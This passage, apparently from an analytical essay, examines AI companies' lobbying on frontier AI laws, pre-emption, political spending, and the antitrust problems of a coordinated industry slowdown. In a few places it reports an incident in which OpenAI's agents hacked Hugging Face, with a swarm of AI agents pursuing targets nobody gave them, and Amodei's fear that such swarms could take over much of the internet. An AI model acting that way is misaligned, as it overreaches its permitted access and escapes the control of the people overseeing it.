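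New York's RAISE Act originally covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models. Anthropic's Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it didn't apply to them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amendments that replaced the spending test with SB 53's revenue test. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass and doesn't mention Clark's doubts.

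| Law or proposal | Threshold | Who it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most capable models (law) | 10²⁵ operations in training | Leading developers from any country that sell in the EU |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs | No known model in 2024, but the next ones from a few giants and any lab that could afford one |
| SB 53 (law) | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, with lighter duties for smaller frontier labs |
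| RAISE Act (law, as amended) | The same | Much the same companies |
| Great American AI Act (2026 draft) | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, with the main duties above $500 million | The same giants, and some mid-sized labs |
| Anthropic's framework (2026 proposal) | 10²⁵ operations, and either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | The same giants, and heavily funded labs with few customers |

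None of these thresholds would cover an ordinary startup, which weakens the claim that AI companies want safety laws to crush small firms. The thresholds differ in how they treat a well-funded newcomer. At the end of 2025, for example, the startup Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars and had no product. Under a revenue test, a lab like that could train a giant model and still count as small, but the threshold in the last row of the table would cover it if it spent enough. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups arguably could meet it, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars.

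Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft Great American AI Act with the two state laws and finds that only the federal draft requires a minimum revenue before a company counts as a frontier developer. A small lab with a very large model would have some duties in California but none under the federal draft.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* surveyed frontier AI bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest ones had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. One explanation, which a former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, is that large companies want laws that match their existing practices, so that only their competitors have to change. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so it may have gained a little in this way. But its main competitors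 published safety frameworks too, and writing a few more documents costs a company like Google almost nothing.

### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies have a fair case for it, since complying with 50 different sets of rules is expensive and one good national law would be simpler. In 2025, however, there was no national law to replace the state laws. A clause in that year's budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

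Meta and OpenAI supported pre-emption, and Google endorsed it alongside a light federal framework, according to the LessWrong list. Anthropic opposed it. Trump then tried to override the states by executive order. A leaked draft of the order blamed the state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", repeating Sacks's charge almost word for word. Pre-emption is a request for fewer rules, at least until Congress passes some. It is hard to describe as a way of raising rivals' costs, since it lowers costs for every company the state laws cover.

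By 2026 the companies were offering more in return for pre-emption of state laws. OpenAI's June blueprint accepted mandatory federal rules for frontier developers, but the Institute for Security and Technology noted that it set out pre-emption in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors meant to replace those laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a similar trade, with mandatory transparency and outside audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked its attention to catastrophic risk but said it did "not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards", ArcaMax reported.

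### Anthropic's public proposal and its draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which outside experts test a model and the government can block its release. Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework, which focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that the company also asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law.

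Four months later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its contents, and several of them differ from the framework:

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may stop a model | The developer skipped the required evaluation or had an inadequate one, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe | The model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
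| Who pays the evaluators | Developers hire them, with public or pooled funding as a possible safeguard | Developers may pay, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| State laws | They stand unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | The bill overrides some of them |

The most important difference is in the first row. Under the framework's main option, an agency could hold back a company's next model just because the company had not had its last one properly tested. Under the draft, the government would have to show that a disaster was imminent, which is very hard for a model that nobody has used yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a court could then stop the model for 45 days.

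AI safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft AI bill, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. More than a dozen civil society groups had recently written to the Senate asking for, at a minimum, binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

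Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rightly replied that people in Washington treat a bill a company circulates as what the company is asking for. A legislator who starts from Anthropic's text will probably end up with something weaker, because other companies will ask for cuts. In Anthropic's defence, its framework had openly listed court orders and limits on the agency's discretion among the options, and the company said it would revise the draft.

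The draft does suggest a commercial motive, but not the one Sacks alleged. A high bar for blocking models would protect OpenAI and Google from the government as much as Anthropic, so it wouldn't give Anthropic an advantage over them. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection, because it had lost its two best products to a government order in June and was about to sell shares to the public.

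Meanwhile, Anthropic was asking state legislatures for tougher laws. Fernandez told WIRED that self-reporting was "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute in Massachusetts over a proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If Congress passed the draft bill, it might override the kind of state laws Anthropic was supporting.

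### The federal bills of late 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had agreed in writing that the government should regulate frontier AI, but they found it harder to agree on a bill. That month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter successor to their earlier draft. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, says it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

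In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. This was the first time it had supported a federal requirement of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of talks on a separate bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. These are real concessions from a company that had asked for a voluntary system 18 months earlier. But they came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when some regulation looked likely and the company had good reason to help write it.

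Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from Punchbowl, a Washington news site, that senators from both parties had been close to a bill in October until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic could have been holding out for stronger rules or weaker ones, so the delay isn't evidence for or against the company. By early December, according to Transformer, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, but the bill set no binding federal safety standards.

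### The dispute over open-weight models

Safety rules could hurt developers of open-weight models the most, since they can't control the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic's framework makes no special provision for them. In extreme cases it would let the government order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, an order only a closed developer could carry out. The framework also measures a model's risk with its safeguards on, but anyone who downloads an open model may be able to remove them. These rules would benefit a company that sells access to closed models, though the added risk from open weights could still justify them if it is large enough.

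Defenders of open models have asked for exemptions. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempts free and open-source AI systems, except for high-risk and certain other uses. When California was debating SB 1047, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. Yew and Judge point out that companies can gain from keeping the term "open-source" vague. Meta calls its Llama models open-source, although many people dispute that they qualify. The label could bring lighter regulation without the openness that people expect in return.

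Meta had a lot to lose from SB 1047. It made its money from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it few sales and made it harder for OpenAI to charge high prices. The early text could have made Meta responsible for what other people did with modified copies. Legislators partly fixed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls and by passing responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model, but the AI Alliance still opposed the bill.

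Nvidia has a less direct interest in open models. Every hospital or bank that runs its own copy of one needs chips, and Nvidia publishes open models itself. If a few closed developers took over the market, Nvidia would depend on them as customers, and some, such as Google, are powerful companies that design their own chips.

Smaller developers could lose the most, because many of them build on open models. In The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, critics of the Hassabis plan argued that open-source developers lack the lawyers and security teams that the big three already have to deal with certification.

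But small companies also make useful spokesmen for large ones. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up the French startup Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had criticized the technology industry, joined the company and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the AI Act. A few months after the negotiations ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

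### Political spending

Companies must disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, though this covered every subject it lobbies on. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. Lobbying disclosures usually list the subject or the bill, but not the lobbyist's position on it.

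Election spending is easier to interpret. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. According to AIAL, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman support, announced more than $100 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

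On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This figure comes from Anthropic's own announcement because Public First Action is a non-profit and, unlike a super PAC, doesn't have to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. These totals date from before most of the 2026 campaign. They show that the opponents of regulation started with several times as much money, and that Anthropic was willing to spend money to support the rules it wanted.

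### From "ethical AI" to AI safety

Well before the current debate about frontier models, critics accused technology companies of using talk of ethics to avoid laws. In a 2019 essay, "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'", Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued that companies had promoted the field to steer governments away from strict rules. In Yew and Judge's summary of the argument, when scandals in 2018 brought calls for regulation, companies shifted the discussion to voluntary principles and technical fixes, such as "unbiased" facial recognition for the police. Ochigame thought companies preferred voluntary principles, followed by rules that required technical adjustments but had little effect on profits. Other critics call this "ethics washing".

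The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied in 2020 that the critics risked "ethics bashing", or dismissing all moral reasoning about technology because companies abuse some of it. The history partly supports Bietti. The best-known study of racial and gender bias in facial analysis also came out of the MIT Media Lab, in 2018, and campaigners used it to argue for bans. San Francisco stopped its police from using facial recognition in 2019. Ochigame's essay is good evidence that companies wanted ethics to replace law, but they didn't always succeed.

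Yew and Judge think AI safety research can also help companies delay regulation. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerous, and they describe the tests as rigorous to make these promises believable. But when a legislator proposes making the tests compulsory, the companies say the science is too young. Governments and universities then help develop the science, which makes the voluntary promises look more respectable and postpones the law again. Yew and Judge claim only that the research can have this effect, not that it fails to make AI safer.

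Their description fits what Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2023 and 2024, but it fits Anthropic less well in 2026. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" but still asks for compulsory evaluations to start within six months of a law's passage. If Anthropic had used the immaturity of the science only as an excuse for delay, it would probably have kept doing so.

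### What researchers have measured

The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about weak or missing rules. Only three mentioned the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most of the experts also thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

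The researchers held these anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, before most of the bills in this section existed. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer, and recruited partly through their own networks. The study is therefore good evidence of what well-informed outsiders believed in early 2024, but weaker evidence of what companies were doing.

AIAL's study sorted 249 cases from 100 news articles into 27 "mechanisms" of capture. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search. The forum articles were already about capture, and lobbying appeared in 40% of them but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The most common justification companies gave, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. "Red tape" came next, in 15.

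Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35, then settled their differences by discussion. This poor agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. Some are also very broad. "Hyping technologies" counts as a mechanism, and so does breaking copyright law, which may be wrong but doesn't influence regulators. The researchers say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. The finding about justifications is more useful, because it suggests that companies mostly argue against rules, at least in the news.

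In the largest of the studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments submitted to government agencies on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, excluding very short comments and mass mailings. They used a language model to identify every source the comments cited and checked its output against a hand-marked sample. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the business rate.

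This study offers little support for the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. However, trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more than three times as much law as businesses did, so some of the more heavily cited arguments may come from them. The study covers businesses of every kind, not just AI developers, and a citation can be worthless. A company that can meet with officials may also not need citations to make its case. Tran and colleagues couldn't tell whether any of the comments changed a rule.

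### Which pattern fits each company

Meta best fits the pattern of lobbying for fewer rules. It asked for exemptions in Europe, opposed SB 1047, supported pre-emption, and has never backed a strict frontier bill before its passage. This record is consistent with both a sincere belief in open models and Meta's business interests.

Google has mostly lobbied for fewer rules, despite Hassabis's proposal for compulsory tests. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute told Google DeepMind to align its policy positions with its leaders' safety commitments. Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have also asked for fewer rules, as one would expect given their interests, and Mistral wanted fewer rules for itself.

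OpenAI has followed the political mood more than the other companies have. It asked for licences when they were popular, voluntary partnership when they were not, and federal audits once some kind of law looked likely. For most of that time, it also tried to weaken or override whichever law was closest to taking effect. Its proposed ban on Chinese models is the clearest case in this record of a company asking for a rule against a particular rival.

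Sacks's theory could plausibly describe only Anthropic, the one large developer that has repeatedly asked for more rules. The theory is weak for domestic rules, because the thresholds Anthropic supports exempt startups and cover Anthropic itself. It fits chip controls better, since the ones Anthropic wants would hold back its Chinese competitors. The leaked draft is the best evidence that commercial interest has shaped Anthropic's domestic lobbying, but it would have weakened the rules for all frontier developers.

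## When is slowing down or withholding a model a restraint on competition?

An AI company that thinks development is moving too fast can lobby for a law, slow down by itself, or agree with its rivals to slow down together. American law may forbid such an agreement. Competitors who agree to produce less usually want to raise prices, and a judge may not excuse AI companies for doing so because they say they are trying to prevent a disaster.

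### Why one company may be unable to slow down alone

Suppose two AI developers are deciding whether to spend six months on safety work before training their next models. If both wait, each ends up with $8 billion, counting the accidents they avoid. If neither waits, each gets $5 billion. If only one waits, it loses customers and gets $2 billion, while its rival gets $10 billion. Each company does better by not waiting, whatever the other does, so neither waits and each gets $5 billion instead of $8 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in the summer of 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the leading AI companies.

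The argument that a lab can't slow down alone has some historical support. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow. But the argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. OpenAI briefly paused some of its own training in 2026 and stayed at the frontier, so a lab can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks.

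Two petrol stations can face the same dilemma over prices. Both would earn more if both charged high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, so drivers get cheap petrol. An agreement between the stations would solve their problem at the drivers' expense, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements.

A joint slowdown could hurt customers in a similar way. Suppose four AI companies each spend $10 billion a year on training new models, mainly because the others do. If they all stop for six months, each saves about $5 billion and none loses subscribers to a better model. Customers keep paying $20 a month for a product that has stopped improving. The companies would have reason to like this deal even if none worried about safety. Unlike the petrol stations' agreement, though, it might also protect people who aren't customers, whom antitrust law mostly ignores.

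### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts use two standards to decide which ones are illegal.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are automatically, or "per se", illegal. A plaintiff needs to prove that the competitors agreed, and the court will not consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants must then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

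A joint pause looks like a limit on output, so Felstead thinks a court might well find it automatically illegal. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that it ordinarily condemns such limits without further inquiry. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college teams can't run a league without some agreements, though the NCAA still lost. AI companies could ask for the same treatment, but the comparison is weak because they don't need an agreement with their rivals to sell a chatbot.

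A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". On this view, Congress has decided that competition is good, and defendants can't argue in court that their industry is too dangerous for it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

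The risk also depends on how the pause works. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it, and other developers should stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme, along with a pause that the law requires:

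| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal automatically |
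| Statute | A law orders developers to stop at a certain level of danger | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, inspect one another and punish cheating. But in court, each of these would be evidence of an agreement between them.

### What the July petition asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives the full text. The petition warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

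The petition did not yet ask anyone to slow down or propose a speed limit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" now but wanted the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. One count, reproduced by thezvi, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The petition was not purely a staff protest against management, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

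The petition creates almost no antitrust risk. Antitrust law allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would benefit them. Allied Tube lost that protection because it had packed the vote of a private association.

### The September statements

On 4 September, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws urged the frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Such an agreement would be legally riskier, and the sponsors' request would not protect the labs in court, because a state can shield private companies from federal antitrust law only if it has a clear policy of restricting competition and supervises the companies itself.

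Eight days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the whole industry slow down for two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of AI agents had pursued targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei knew that the second step was legally awkward, and he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani,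 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, responded favourably the same day. Altman wanted consistent federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a law.

Amodei also wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because studying the weak models of that time would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. This explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic was also behind its rivals in 2023 and had a much stronger position by 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

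President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that later that month he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can do all of these things by itself, so they raise few antitrust problems. Trump's approval would not have protected an agreement to slow down. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that tacit approval from federal officials would not excuse a scheme by oil companies to raise prices.

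### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown agreement

On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, to slow down. The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

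The weak point in an antitrust claim is whether the companies agreed to anything. Competitors can make an agreement in public if one company issues an invitation and the others accept it, but a company that praises an essay hasn't thereby promised to delay a product. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, since competitors often behave alike without one.

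*Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began months earlier. That allegation has some support from OpenAI, whose representatives told reporters in September that the company had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to ABC News. Talks are better evidence of an agreement than a few friendly posts, though they are not an agreement either. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down, or would have, and that customers were harmed as a result.

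The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements. So he shares some of Amodei's fears but disagrees about who should act on them.

As of 19 September, the companies had not commented on the suit, and the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other subscribers.

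### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an antitrust exemption on 23 July, five days before the petition. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the exemption mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. For example, if one company caught a Chinese rival distilling its model, it could warn the others without worrying about a lawsuit.

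The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes further. It would also let companies agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI, as long as their only purpose was to reduce a security risk on the bill's list. The list includes help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to either. The provision could cover much of what Amodei proposed in September.

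The bill requires companies to describe the risk and the planned restriction to the Justice Department before they act. If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Attorney General can also seek to stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase overall security risks.

But the companies only have to notify the department, not get its approval, and the public can't see the notices. The clause that preserves the ban on price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts refers only to exchanging information and assistance, not to agreements to delay. Senator Adam Schiff's office says in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) that all these practices would stay illegal. A court would probably agree, since companies can hardly fix prices for the exclusive purpose of security, but Congress could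 remove the doubt by changing one cross-reference.

The words "exclusive purpose" could also cause trouble for companies with mixed motives. Suppose three developers find that their next models can help someone make a virus, and agree to hold them back for 90 days. One of the models would have taken many customers from the other two companies. The danger is real, but the delay also protects those two companies' sales. The bill allows other purposes only if they are an "insubstantial part", so the companies could lose their defence over an email showing that a sales director was relieved by the delay. The requirement would deter sham safety agreements, but it might also deter some good ones.

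### Felstead's case for legal room and the critics' reply

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the AI industry and the one most likely to break antitrust law. He wants the government to provide a narrow way to arrange one, with conditions that keep companies from using it to collude, rather than a general exemption for AI companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. He thinks it would be better still for Congress to order developers to stop at certain levels of danger.

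According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Anthropic had asked regulators for similar guidance. Google supports the Banks and Schiff bill, as do some groups with no models to sell, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that antitrust law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

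Opponents think an antitrust exemption would protect the companies that are already ahead. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture*, The Alpena News, 2026).

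Erickson's points about liability and Meta are stronger than his familiar one that audits burden startups most, since Amodei's plan applies to frontier companies. He notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability, which would cost a company more as its products did more harm. He also thinks the main target is Meta, whose open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones and would soon catch up unless Washington stopped them. The four companies in the lawsuit would lose their lead if they slowed down while Meta and the Chinese developers did not, so they have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want a slowdown that binds everyone.

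Who benefits from a slowdown depends on its rules. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead. If a rule limits how fast every company may improve its models, the leader stays six months ahead and no longer has to worry about a rival's sudden breakthrough. If nobody may exceed a certain level of ability until researchers have solved a safety problem, the leader has to wait at that level while the others catch up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would therefore prefer the limit on the rate of improvement. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes his plan easier for companies to accept, but it also gives his critics a reason to suspect it.

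In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable. He called for legislation that would include independent testing and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without human help. Such a law would mostly solve the antitrust problem, but it could still favour the leading company, depending on how Congress wrote the limits.

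### GPT-2 and Mythos

A company that decides on its own to hold back a model has made no agreement with a rival, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. Section 2 covers companies that act alone, but only if they have monopoly power or are dangerously close to getting it, and American courts generally let a company choose its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and with Google, so a lawsuit over an unreleased model would probably fail. Critics have mostly complained instead that calling a model too dangerous to release is a way to advertise it.

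GPT-2 is an often-cited example. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the 1.5-billion-parameter language model but released only a much smaller version because it worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. Dario Amodei was one of the researchers who built the model, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, publicly defended the decision. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 of computing.

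The fact that GPT-2 now looks harmless doesn't prove OpenAI was insincere when it withheld the model. It didn't know in February what people would do with GPT-2, and waiting nine months let it find out without losing sales, since it wasn't selling the model. The delay was also good publicity, because newspapers around the world wrote about an AI supposedly too dangerous to release.

Axios recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, including some flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June, when Amodei called for mandatory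 testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would again accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as "a marketing ploy".

Outsiders tested Mythos, and it did well. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-protected company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found.

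Other tests suggested that Mythos was less exceptional than the announcement implied. AISLE, a startup that sells AI security tools, gave small, cheap models just the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and many of the models found them. Mythos had a much harder task, because it had to search whole programs and then write working attacks. A more serious challenge to Anthropic's caution came within weeks, when the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ordinary customers could buy, did about as well as Mythos on its hacking tests.

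Mythos could do roughly what Anthropic said, and its partners used the time to fix real flaws, so the evidence doesn't support the view that the danger was only advertising. But Anthropic's restrictions kept these abilities from the public for only a short time, because a competitor soon sold something similar. The announcement was also excellent advertising, since a company buying AI to write software would want the model that is best at finding software flaws. It may have been costly too. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales before it released a version called Fable 5, and within days the US government suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

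The limited release also affected competition among Anthropic's customers. CrowdStrike could use Mythos in April, while a competing security startup probably could not. Anthropic had a sensible reason to start with large companies, because they protect the most people and are easier to vet. But if every dangerous model goes to the same partners first, a safety policy will keep giving the largest companies a head start.

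### Hidden limits on Fable 5

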